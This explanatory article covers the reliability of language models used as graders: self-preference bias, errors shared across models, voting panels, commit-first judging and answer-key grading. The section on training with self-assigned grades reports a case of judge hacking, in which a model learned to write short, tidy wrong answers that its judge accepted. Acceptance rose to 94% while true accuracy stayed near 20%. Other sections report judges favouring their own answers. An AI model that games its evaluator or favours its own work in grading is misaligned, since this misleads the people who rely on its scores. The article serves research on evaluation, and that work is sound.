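Self-preference might need room for opinion, in which case precise criteria should remove it. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that the judge marks one by one as met or not met. They calculated a ratio for each of twelve judges:

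ratio = share of failed criteria that the judge marks as met in its own answers / the same share in answers from unrelated models.

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, even for a lenient judge. On IFEval, where a program can check criteria such as "no commas", eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but only two were statistically significant. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, each criterion was a test that the candidate's program should pass. The judge predicted the result, and running the program showed whether the prediction was correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 1.8, the open model gpt-oss-120b had 6.0, and GPT-5 had 20.2.

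GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge on LiveCodeBench, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Its ratio can be so high because it rarely passed other models' failures. For example, a judge that wrongly passes 20% of its own failures and 1% of other models' failures has a ratio of 20.

These ratios show that the judges are too generous to their own programs, but not why. If GPT-5 misread a problem when it wrote the program, it may well misread the problem again as a judge and think the program is correct. Pombal and colleagues considered the related possibility that a strong model's errors are hard for any judge to detect. They grouped the programs by how accurately all twelve judges had graded them and recalculated the ratios. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups, while gpt-oss-120b's fell to 1.1 in the hardest. This grouping controls for errors that judges in general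 find hard to detect, but not for errors that only GPT-5 misses, which are the ones we would expect if GPT-5 had the same gap in knowledge as writer and judge.

HealthBench has 5,000 medical conversations and more than 48,000 human-written criteria, many of which are matters of opinion. The reference here was the majority verdict of five judges from different model families. After correction for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 scored itself 4 to 5 points too high out of 100, which could decide the order of two leading models. Gemma 3 4B scored itself almost 11 points too high. The Llama judges were harder on their own answers than on those of unrelated models. Self-preference was stronger for criteria that describe a fault, and for topics such as communication and emergency referrals, than for accuracy.

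One comparison on HealthBench resembles Roytburg and colleagues' control. Among criteria that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, GPT-5 as the judge was 1.46 times as likely to pass its own answer as Claude's. The criteria are the same for both models, so their difficulty can't explain the difference, although the two answers may have failed in different ways.

Pombal and colleagues also examined length, familiarity and self-recognition as possible causes of self-preference. On LiveCodeBench and HealthBench, self-preference was stronger for longer answers, perhaps because errors in them are harder to find.

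In 2024, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed that judges favour their own text because it is familiar. They argued that judges prefer text with low perplexity, meaning wording the model can easily predict, and that a model's own text usually has low perplexity. If this were the whole explanation, self-preference should disappear when the judge's own answers and other models' answers are equally familiar. But on LiveCodeBench, the nine open judges still had a combined ratio of 1.48 among the most familiar quarter of answers. The ratio on HealthBench was 1.03, but this is little evidence either way because these judges had hardly any self-preference there on average.

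Pombal and colleagues tested self-recognition by asking the open judges whether they had written each answer. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for the judges' own answers that they recognized and 0.72 for those they didn't. This fits the account of Panickssery and colleagues, but recognition may not be the cause. A judge may say it wrote a program because the program solves the problem the way the judge would, and the judge is also likely to share the mistakes in such a program.

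### What happens when the answer has a label?

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, separated authorship from writing style by having models judge selections from a fixed list instead of text they had written. Ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a list of 200. Every model then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made each one. Although the list's wording was the same for every model, a simple classifier could identify the model from its choices half the time, against 10% by chance.

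Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher scores on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, giving its own selections 4.88 and the others 3.79, but almost every other judge also ranked its selections among the best. After the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, self-preference was 0.18 points with all ten judges and 0.003 points without the two that gave nearly everything the same scores. The effect was also not significant in a statistical model that kept all ten judges but let self-preference vary by judge.

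In a second experiment, the judges scored selections labelled either "your own selection" or "another language model", and half the labels were false. The same selection scored 0.43 points higher with the "own" label than with the "other" label, and whether the judge had actually made the selection had no measurable effect on the score. Compared with their scores without labels, six judges scored higher for "own" and lower for "other". GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for "other", while Claude Opus 4.7 only raised its scores for "own".

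Chae and colleagues repeated the label test with research proposals written by the models and found a smaller effect on the overall score, about 0.2 points on a 10-point scale. The "own" label lowered the feasibility score, so it doesn't make the judge more generous on every criterion. They did not test questions with a known correct answer, where a judge has less room to adjust its grade.

They argue that familiarity can't explain these results, since a label changes the score of an identical selection. They think the score depends on whether the judge identifies the work as its own. That is plausible, but a model that follows an explicit label may not be able to recognize its own text without one. The blind experiment also removed the wording, which would normally contain most of the evidence of authorship.

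### Which remedies work?

The easiest precaution is to leave out who wrote the answer. This may be difficult when a model checks its answer in the same conversation where it gave it, because the conversation shows who wrote it. Chae and colleagues warn that pipelines in which a model revises its own work may have this problem, though they didn't test whether hiding authorship solves it.

Rewriting an answer can also hide which model wrote it. Mahbub and Feng tried this with synonyms and paraphrases on answers to reading-comprehension questions. When Roytburg and colleagues reproduced that setup with their own control, two of the three judges showed no excess preference for their own answers that rewriting could remove, and the third showed an excess of 6.5 points.

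Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair in the same style. With an "attractive" style, Llama 3.1 8B's DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. With a humorous style, Qwen2.5 7B's score fell from 8.4 to 5.9. Part of each drop may be unrelated to authorship. If the rewriting made the two answers more equal in quality, the gold judgment would move towards 50%, and the DBG score of a judge that guesses would fall too.

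After a Llama model and a Qwen model were trained on the same set of conversations, both had lower DBG scores, probably because they wrote and judged more alike. That could reduce favouritism, but it might also lead the models to share more mistakes.

Yang and colleagues instead told the judge to compare two answers separately on each of five criteria (relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity), and the answer that won on most of them won overall. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average among the models with a strong bias.

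More reasoning doesn't reliably reduce self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues found that writing out the reasoning before voting reduced it in some judges and increased it in others, including several Qwen models. In the rubric study, high-effort reasoning raised the share of Claude Sonnet 4.5's IFEval verdicts that were correct from 84% to 92%, but its ratio also rose, from 0.98 to 1.63. The uncertainty ranges of the two ratios overlap, so that increase may be due to chance.

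None of these remedies gives the judge the missing fact. If someone rewrites "Virgil van Dijk" as "The goals came from the Dutch captain, van Dijk", the judge may no longer recognize its own style, but it still lacks the correct name. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and, as a judge, accepts all 70 correct answers and 18 of the 30 wrong ones, for a reported accuracy of 88%. If self-preference causes a tenth of the false accepts, roughly the share that Roytburg and colleagues found in their comparisons, removing it entirely would lower the reported accuracy to about 86%, still 16 points above the true accuracy of 70%.

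## Can another judge, a panel or solving the question first replace the key?

A judge with no self-preference can still lack the facts it needs to grade an answer. Someone without an answer key could use a different model as the judge, let several models vote, or have the judge solve each question before grading the answer. All of these can reduce errors, but only to the extent that some model in the process can find the right answer.

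### Do different models make different mistakes?

A second model catches the candidate's mistakes only if it doesn't make the same ones. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Stanford University's HELM leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong.

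On HELM, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question there has three wrong options, so random choice among them would produce a match a third of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. These percentages are estimates of c in the inflation formula, so the invented value of 0.6 in the worked example was realistic for questions with four options.

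Some of this overlap probably has nothing to do with how the models were built, because some wrong options look more plausible than others and two unrelated models may both choose them. The overlap affects the grade in the same way whatever its cause.

Models from the same company shared more errors than models from different companies, by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2 on HELM. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. In an extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

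Kim and colleagues then used the most accurate model from each company as a judge, treating its answers as the key. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. These results match the formula, which is unsurprising because the experiment and the formula share the same assumption about how a judge works.

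In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested nine judges that marked free-text answers right or wrong without a key. They took 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions that make sense without their options and gave each one to 39 models twice, once with the options and once without. The judges marked the answers given without options, and the researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to the judge.

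Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so the similarity measure has to correct for accuracy. It has the same form as Cohen's kappa but defines chance agreement differently. Chance agreement here is how often two models with the same accuracies as the pair being compared would agree if their correct answers were independent and their wrong answers were spread evenly over the wrong options. For two models that are each right on 60% of four-option questions, it is 0.6 × 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.4) / 3, or about 0.41. If they agree on 70% of the questions, their similarity is (0.70 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41), or about 0.49. The full measure, called CAPA, uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, so it also reflects the models' confidence.

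All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%, so the judge ranked the less accurate model higher.

Accuracy explains part of the correlation, because better models both deserve higher scores and resemble a capable judge more closely. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. They call this affinity bias, after the tendency of human interviewers to favour candidates like themselves. Shared mistakes could produce the same result without any favouritism. Like Kim and colleagues, they found that as models become more capable,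 their mistakes become more alike.

A different model is still usually a better judge than the candidate itself. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared models checking their own solutions, those of closely related models and those of other model families. Checking across families was often the most useful, and its advantage over self-checking grew as models became stronger. This is compatible with the studies of shared errors. If two models give the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both fail, the judge can still reject the candidate's answers to the other 40%, as well as its mistakes on questions the judge can answer. A model grading itself is much less likely to disagree with the answer.

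Even a judge with a very different design may repeat the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers, with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 5,003 human-labeled judgments. Where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96% of the other judges' verdicts repeated its error, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent. Sending Jev's uncertain cases to one of the other judges improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge. Many of the judgments were ratings of qualities such as an essay's style, so some of the shared errors may come from conventions that the human raters followed but nobody explained to the models.

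### How much is a vote worth?

In 2024, Verga and colleagues proposed replacing a single large judge with a panel of smaller models from different companies. The idea goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each voter is right more than half the time and the voters err independently, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the panel grows, with its accuracy approaching 100%.

If three judges each grade 80% of answers correctly and their errors are independent, all three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of answers, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%. The majority is therefore right on 89.6% of answers, nearly 10 percentage points more than one judge.

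Now suppose that on a share r of the answers, the three judges give the same verdict as if one judge had voted three times, and that they vote independently on the rest. The correlation between any two judges' errors is then r, and the majority is right with probability 0.8r + 0.896(1 − r). Statisticians also express the loss as an effective number of judges. For n judges with an average error correlation of r, it is

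effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r).

| Error correlation | Effective number of judges | Majority is right | All three are wrong | Unanimous verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 89.6% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| 0.21 | 2.1 | 87.6% | 4.8% | 7.8% |
| 0.56 | 1.4 | 84.2% | 11.6% | 14.6% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

When the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.21, the majority vote is only 2 points less accurate than with independent errors, but all three judges are wrong six times as often. Shared errors are therefore most harmful when someone treats a unanimous vote as almost certain to be right. If all three judges were trained on the same misleading articles about van Dijk, they will all accept him as the scorer.

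The correlations of 0.21 and 0.56 come from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim's *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026). They made ten judges by giving five open models two prompts each, and had them choose the better response in 1,133 pairs where the preferred response was known. The average error correlation was 0.21, so the ten judges had an effective number of about 3.5. That number describes how precise the average vote is, and doesn't mean that a panel of three or four judges would be as accurate as all ten.

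Shared errors can also make a difference between two systems look more certain than it is. Ten judges who each vote on 100 pairs produce 1,000 votes, but votes on the same pair tend to be right or wrong together. A significance test that treats every vote as independent will therefore overstate the evidence. A sounder test treats each pair as one observation. Hossain and colleagues ran both tests on thousands of resampled sets of 100 pairs. On one category of question, the difference was significant in 79% of the sets when votes were treated as independent and in 52% when each pair was one observation. In 28% of the sets, it was significant only when votes were treated as independent.

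The 28% was the highest figure for any category. The figure was 22% for questions about facts and at most 2% for mathematics and for precise instructions. The researchers were comparing preferred responses with rejected ones, so there was a real difference to find. The 28% therefore isn't a rate of false conclusions, though the first test did overstate how much evidence the votes provided for that difference.

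Better judges had more strongly correlated errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of the pairs. They come from three different companies, but their average error correlation was 0.56, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely more often than one of them alone. Adding weaker open models and other frontier models raised the panel's effective number of judges to 3.8, but the larger panel's majority vote was right only 91.5% of the time. More independent votes help little if the added judges are much less accurate.

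*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found even less benefit from a larger panel. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 examples each labelled by 100 people. The panel's effective number of votes was 2.2. Its majority vote matched the most common human label 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% in a simulation with independent errors. When all nine judges gave the same label, it was right 90.9% of the time. Methods that weight the judges by their accuracy recovered at most 11% of the shortfall, even with access to the correct labels.

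The comparison with the best judge is a little unfair to panels, since nobody can identify the best judge without labelled examples. The average judge in Kohli's study was right about 67.5% of the time, so the panel would have done better than a judge picked at random. Kohli suggests that Verga and colleagues found that panels help because they compared them with the average judge. Kohli's examples were also ones on which people often disagree, and models may share fewer errors on questions with a clear answer. A panel is a reasonable protection against one judge's peculiarities, but not against a mistake that most of its members make.

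### Training on self-assigned grades

Shared mistakes become more serious when a model trains on a judge's grades. The model learns to give more of the kinds of answer that the judge accepts, whether or not they are correct. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) gives an example from one such run. A word problem says that Willowdale has 2,000 people, that Roseville has 500 fewer than three times as many, and that Sun City has 1,000 more than twice as many as Roseville. Sun City so has 12,000 people. The model wrote that 3 × 2,000 − 500 = 550, forgot to double the result and answered 1,550. A weak judge accepted the answer, which was short and in the expected format.

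Zhou (2026) measured how far this can go. The study, *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, is a single-author preprint on small open models, mainly Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. A model wrote four answers to each question from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and then graded them without a key. Zhou then paired each accepted answer used for training with a rejected one and trained the model to prefer the accepted answer. The model went through this process, a form of self-play, twice.

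Zhou ran a hidden audit to find out whether the model was really improving. A program compared each final answer with the answer key and counted only exact matches. The key never appeared in a prompt or influenced training, so the model could not learn to score higher on the audit without getting more answers right. Exact match is a poor test for answers in words, but it works well here because every answer is a whole number.

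For the 4-billion-parameter model, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. Without the audit, the training would have looked like a success. The judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers before training and 91% afterwards. The new wrong answers were shorter on average and tidily written, with arithmetic mistakes.

Zhou also trained the model with the exact-match result as the reward, keeping everything else the same. The judge's acceptance rate then hardly changed relative to true accuracy, which rose by about 3 points. So the inflation came from the judge's grades, not the training method. The small gain also shows that the model learned little in two rounds even with perfect grades.

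Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low, at 20%, by having the model answer in a format that left little room for reasoning. This was because a judge inflates the score by accepting wrong answers, so inflation can never exceed the share of answers that are wrong. When the model could reason at length, it was right about 84% of the time and the inflation was only 9 points. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, accuracy was 89% and the judge's score was slightly lower. The risk of inflation is therefore greatest on tasks that a model still usually fails, which are often the ones people most want to train it on.

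When three judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families had to accept an answer unanimously, they still accepted 55% of the trained model's wrong answers, only slightly fewer than the strictest of the three accepted alone. Training against this panel raised the share of wrong answers it accepted unanimously from 41% to 73%. A larger Qwen judge not used in the training also accepted more of them.

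The effect doesn't appear every time. In five runs with a Gemma model, the judge's acceptance rate rose sharply in three and stayed about the same in two, while accuracy didn't change in any. Other researchers have reported that training on self-assigned grades can improve a model's performance, and Zhou doesn't dispute this. But a rising self-assigned grade is not evidence of improvement. Testing for improvement requires a check that the training can't influence, and for questions with a single answer that means keeping some answer keys hidden.

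### Does it help to solve the question first?

The judge in Zhou's experiment could have caught most of these errors. When it solved the same problems with room to reason, it was right 93% of the time. But after training, it accepted nine out of ten wrong answers. Seeing an answer apparently kept it from using what it could work out on its own.

Telling the judge to solve the problem independently and to reject the answer if uncertain didn't help much, because the judge could still see the candidate's answer. It accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own final answer before comparing the two, and to accept the candidate's answer only if they matched. The judge could still see the candidate's answer, but it now accepted only 1.2% of the wrong ones, or about one answer in this test of 128 questions. On the full set of 1,319 questions, a judge that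 couldn't see the candidate's answer until it had solved the problem accepted about 1% of the wrong answers and 97% of the right ones.

The committed answer works because it gives the judge something to compare with. A judge that has already written 12,000 can easily see that 1,550 is different, however convincing the explanation. If it answers independently of the candidate, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false-accept rate can't exceed its own error rate on those questions. Zhou points out that a judge with a higher rate must be letting the candidate's answer influence it. The judge with a false-accept rate of 71.9% had an error rate of 7%, so the candidate's answers were clearly influencing it.

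Some of the improvement may come from longer reasoning. In the runs with the Gemma model, the judge that solved the problem first could write up to 2,048 tokens (pieces of words), while the ordinary judge could write only 256.

*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested a milder version of this method with eleven judges on 21 tasks. Each judge first answered the question, then graded with its own answer as a reference. When the judges used ordinary step-by-step judging on MMLU-Pro instead, all of them marked too many answers correct, by 11 to 22 percentage points. They often accepted wrong answers even to questions they had answered correctly themselves. Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3, for example, scored only around 60% on such cases.

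Lin and colleagues then measured the correlation between a judge's success at answering a question and its success at grading answers to it, controlling for whether the candidate was right. Giving a judge its own answer raised this correlation by 0.35 on average. The correlation also rises if the judge gets worse at grading questions it can't answer, so an increase doesn't necessarily mean better grading. On MMLU-Pro, the method improved grading only for judges that could answer more than about half the questions. Lin and colleagues don't expect the same threshold on other tasks, and they warn that a judge whose own answer is wrong may reject a correct one.

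Solving first worked so well for Zhou because the judge could solve nearly all the problems, and its main weakness was being persuaded by the answers it saw. Solving first removes that weakness, but it can't supply missing knowledge. Krumdick and colleagues found that a judge's own answer makes a poor reference on questions the judge has failed, since the judge still accepts its own mistake and rejects the right answer.

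### What solving first costs

*Competence, Not Accuracy* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes both kinds of error with a simple model. Suppose a judge finds the right answer with probability p on questions with k possible answers, and its mistakes fall evenly on the k − 1 wrong ones. If it accepts only answers that match its own, it accepts a right answer with probability p and a wrong answer with probability (1 − p) / (k − 1). A judge that solves 70% of four-option questions would accept 70% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. A judge does better than guessing only if p is greater than 1/k.

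Free-text questions have many more possible answers, so unrelated mistakes would rarely match and the judge would accept almost no wrong answers. But models' mistakes are related. If the judge's wrong answers matched the candidate's 60% of the time, as on HELM, the judge would accept 0.3 × 0.6 = 18% of the wrong answers instead of 10%.

In either case it would reject 30% of the right answers, so a candidate that is right on 80 of 100 questions would score about 60. Ordinary judges usually make the opposite error and accept wrong answers. In *SLMJury* (2026), false accepts made up 60% to 65% of the three best small judges' errors. Solving first can therefore turn a score that is too high into one that is too low, particularly when the candidate is stronger than the judge.

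Zhou found that the method can also fail to reduce false accepts. A small Qwen model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems, and Zhou selected the ones a judge rated highest. When a judge with 8 billion parameters committed to its own solution first, the gap between its acceptance rate and the share of programs that passed hidden tests fell from 38 to 23 points. With a judge of 1.7 billion parameters, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points.

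A larger judge doesn't necessarily avoid this. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge short Python programs written by Claude Sonnet 5. The score combined the judge's grade with the results of visible tests, and the best programs in each round served as examples for the next. Hidden tests showed which programs were correct. This was another small, single-author study. It used four programming tasks, and two of them produced no errors for the judge to miss.

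One task was to merge overlapping or touching intervals, such as (1, 2) and (2, 3). Many of the programs also merged (1, 2) and (3, 4), which don't touch. Opus 4.8 described what the faulty line of code did and gave that as a reason for a perfect score. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs scored highly despite failing the hidden tests. When the judge had to write its own solution first, the number fell to zero in both.

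On the other task, reading durations written as text, the judge's own program accepted badly formed inputs it should have rejected. Having the judge solve the task first raised the number of faulty programs with high scores from 37 and 41 in the two ordinary runs to 50 and 75. By the end of one run, the programs had almost perfect scores and passed exactly the same share of hidden tests as the judge's solution.

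Gozel also tested whether these results could be predicted by having each judge attempt the tasks three times and running the hidden tests on its solutions. Opus 4.8 never solved the duration task and solved the interval task only once, so its success on the interval task with the commit-first method may have been partly luck. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, solved the interval task all three times. When Haiku was the ordinary judge, only 4 of the 96 programs in the run scored highly despite failing the hidden tests, so Opus, though more capable in general, was the worse judge for this task.

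Few people seem to use the method so far. Gozel examined the standard judge settings in eight popular evaluation packages. Of the 24 settings meant for tasks with a right answer, none required the judge to commit to an answer first. Thirteen supplied a reference answer, and nine had the judge work through the problem with the candidate's answer already in view. Zhou's judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers under a similar instruction.

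Testing the judge on the tasks beforehand costs very little. Gozel's twelve attempts with Opus 4.8 cost about 15 pence. But it requires hidden checks or known-correct answers for at least a sample of the tasks, and a good result on that sample doesn't show which of the judge's other answers are wrong.

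## What changes when the judge is given the answer key?

A judge that solves each question first can only grade as well as it can solve. An answer key replaces the judge's own answer with one known to be correct.

### Grading one answer

One MMLU-Pro question asks for the total change in entropy when 14 grams of nitrogen doubles its volume in an isothermal reversible expansion. Chandak and colleagues print the response of the open model Gemma 3 27B, which applied the usual formula for an expanding gas and answered 2.89 J/K. The candidate model receives only the question, without the key or any options. The judge receives the question, the response and the key, which is "0 J/K". It finds the final answer in the response, compares it with the key and returns a fixed label that a program can count, such as 0 for no match or 1 for a match.

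Gemma's formula gives the entropy change of the gas alone, but the question asks for the total. In a reversible process, the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains, so the total is 0. A judge without the key could easily make the same mistake and accept 2.89, while a judge with the key only has to compare 2.89 with the correct answer.

Hiding the options also matters. When Gemma saw the ten options for the same question, it calculated 2.88, found no match and chose the nearest option, 3.2 J/K. That was wrong too, but on another question the nearest option could be right. The correct option here was also the only one without a unit, so a model could have picked it as the odd one out.

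### Two grading prompts

Wei and colleagues publish the whole prompt for SimpleQA's judge. It contains sample answers for each grade, then a list of rules, then the new question, key and answer. Most of the rules prevent a particular kind of wrong grade:

- Only the meaning counts, not capital letters, punctuation, grammar or order. This prevents the false rejects of exact match, such as rejecting "sasha and malia obama".
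- An answer may express doubt if it contains the whole key and nothing that contradicts it. Otherwise the score would partly depend on how confident the candidate sounds.
- A contradiction makes the answer incorrect, even if the candidate hedges. This stops a candidate from earning credit by listing several guesses, as in "either Malia and Sasha" or "Malia and Jackie".
- The answer may leave out what the question already implies. "Michelle" is enough when the question asks for the name of Barack Obama's wife.
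- A misspelled name counts if it is clearly the same name, so the score doesn't depend on spelling.
- The judge must return a single letter and nothing else, so that a program can read the grade. The price is that the judge can't write out a comparison first.

The third grade, "not attempted", separates candidates that decline to answer when unsure from candidates that guess. In Wei and colleagues' results, GPT-4o answered 38% of the questions correctly and 61% incorrectly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 29% correctly, but it also gave fewer wrong answers, 36%, because it declined to answer about a third of the questions. Grading with only two grades would have hidden that difference. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), which announced the benchmark, describes the ideal model as one that gives as many correct answers and as few incorrect ones as possible.

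Choosing between the two lower grades can require some inference. If the key is "Malia and Sasha", an answer that omits the names but mentions that Obama has two children gets "not attempted", while one that mentions three children gets "incorrect", because the two names in the key imply that he has two.

Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with the judge on two. They also had a person answer 1,000 of the questions. The judge rejected 56 of those answers, but the researchers found that 15 of the 56 were correct. So more than a quarter of the rejections were mistakes, although the judge wrongly rejected less than 2% of the correct answers. The researchers did not check the other 944 answers for false accepts.

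*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) needs a different kind of prompt. Its 2,500 questions cover dozens of academic subjects, and a response may contain a long derivation before the answer. Scale AI, which runs a leaderboard for the exam, asks each candidate for a final answer and a confidence estimate. OpenAI's o3-mini then extracts the final answer, compares it with the key and returns the result in a fixed format. Code for the exam from Hazy Research, a group at Stanford, puts the extracted answer on its own line.

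Extracting the final answer first keeps the judge from matching the key to a number that appears only in the working. If a candidate writes "0 J/K" halfway through but concludes with 2.89, the judge has to compare 2.89 with the key. The extracted answer also lets a person see later whether a wrong grade came from misreading the response or from comparing the answer with the key incorrectly.

The exam's prompt also tells the judge to compare the two answers and not to solve the problem. Without this instruction, a judge might work out its own answer and grade against that, which would bring back the errors the key should remove. Scale Labs reports that every model measured at the exam's first publication scored below 10%, so a judge of that time that graded against its own answer would nearly always have used a wrong one.

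### Does matching agree with the true grades?

Chandak and colleagues tested this first on the hardest level of MATH. They graded Qwen2.5 7B's answers in several ways and compared the grades with those of math-verify, a program that uses fixed rules to check whether two mathematical expressions are equal. The table shows how well each method agreed with the program, measured by Scott's pi.

| Method | Scott's pi |
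|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 with the key | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 1.7B with the key | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 without the key | 0.72 |
| Candidate judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Option to which the candidate assigns the highest probability | 0.07 |

About half of Qwen's answers were right, so chance agreement is close to 50%. A pi of 0.97 therefore means agreement on more than 98% of the answers, and a pi of 0.72 means roughly 86%. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters, nearly 400 times as many as the small Qwen judge, but without the key it made many more mistakes.

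A method can get the average right and still grade individual answers badly. When the candidate judged each option separately, its accuracy was about 50%, close to the 52% from matching, but the pi was only 0.43. The method passed many questions that the candidate had answered wrongly in its own words and failed about as many that it had answered correctly. By contrast, 85% of the errors in multiple choice gave credit for questions that the candidate couldn't answer without options.

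No program can grade the worded answers in MMLU-Pro or in GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Two of the researchers therefore graded about 800 responses on each benchmark from four candidate models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 32B. They compared each response with the key, using web searches and calculators when needed. They also rated whether each question made sense without its options and had only one correct answer. The analysis includes only questions both graders approved, 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond.

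On both benchmarks, the two people agreed with each other most closely, and the judges with the key were the next closest to the human grades. Qwen3 4B was almost as close to those grades as a second person, and larger DeepSeek and Llama models were within the range of human disagreement. All the judges without the key agreed less with the human grades, and multiple choice agreed least.

More than 80% of the errors that DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini made without the key were false accepts. That figure understates the imbalance if right answers outnumbered wrong ones. For example, if 60% of the answers were right, a judge with this pattern would be at least six times as likely to misgrade a wrong answer as a right one.

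The human graders also had the answer key, so their agreement with the judges shows that the judges compare answers with the key much as people do. This agreement is evidence about correctness only because the researchers had removed questions with several right answers. That excluded many questions in law, psychology and history, and left mostly science and mathematics, so the results are strongest for technical questions with short answers.

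Matching also requires a fairly recent judge. Even with the answer key, Llama 2 7B, from July 2023, agreed with people only about as well as multiple choice did. Chandak and colleagues conclude that the method became reliable only with later models.

### Rankings and cost

Chandak and colleagues compared the rankings of 17 models and found that multiple choice raises some models' scores more than others', which changes their order. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked higher when the models had to answer in their own words. Gemma 3 27B and a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, as did WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout on GPQA-Diamond. The researchers suggest that the models that rose had more training for conversation, where nobody supplies options.

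Scores on GPQA-Diamond also fell by more than 20 points, and the best model reached about 60%. A benchmark that seems almost solved as multiple choice can therefore still be difficult in free text.

The choice of judge mattered much less. DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3 4B produced slightly different rankings when grading against the key, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Chandak and colleagues found no sign that these judges favoured their own answers. That fits the task, which leaves little room for favouritism, since "Virgil van Dijk" doesn't match "Wout Weghorst" whichever model gave the answer.

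Grading against the key cost no more than multiple choice, even with DeepSeek V3 as the judge, and could cost less with Llama 4 Scout. Most of the money goes on the candidates' responses, and the judge adds little because it usually has only a short comparison to make. Multiple choice made those responses longer for all the models. They often solved the problem first, failed to find their answer among the options, and then started again or examined each option in turn.

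### The same judges with and without the key

Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested more judges on more kinds of answer in *VerifyBench*. They wanted a standard test for judges that compare answers with a key, which developers now use to train reasoning models. They collected questions in mathematics, logic and general reasoning from 41 sources and had 22 models answer them. At least two people checked the grade of each selected answer, and a third settled disagreements. The benchmark has 1,000 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, so a judge that guesses scores 50%.

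The researchers then made a harder set. They had five judges with the key grade about 1.45 million answers and looked for those on which the judges split three to two. People graded a sample of these, which left 1,000 answers, 291 right and 709 wrong. The table shows the share of answers each judge graded correctly, for some of the judges. The researchers tested judges without the key only on the ordinary set.

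| Judge | Ordinary set, no key | Ordinary set, key | Hard set, key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 80.2% | 93.8% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 78.9% | 95.8% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 74.4% | 92.0% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 62.1% | 81.1% | 51.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.0% | 83.3% | 54.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.1% | 73.1% | 43.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.5% | 44.2% | 25.6% |

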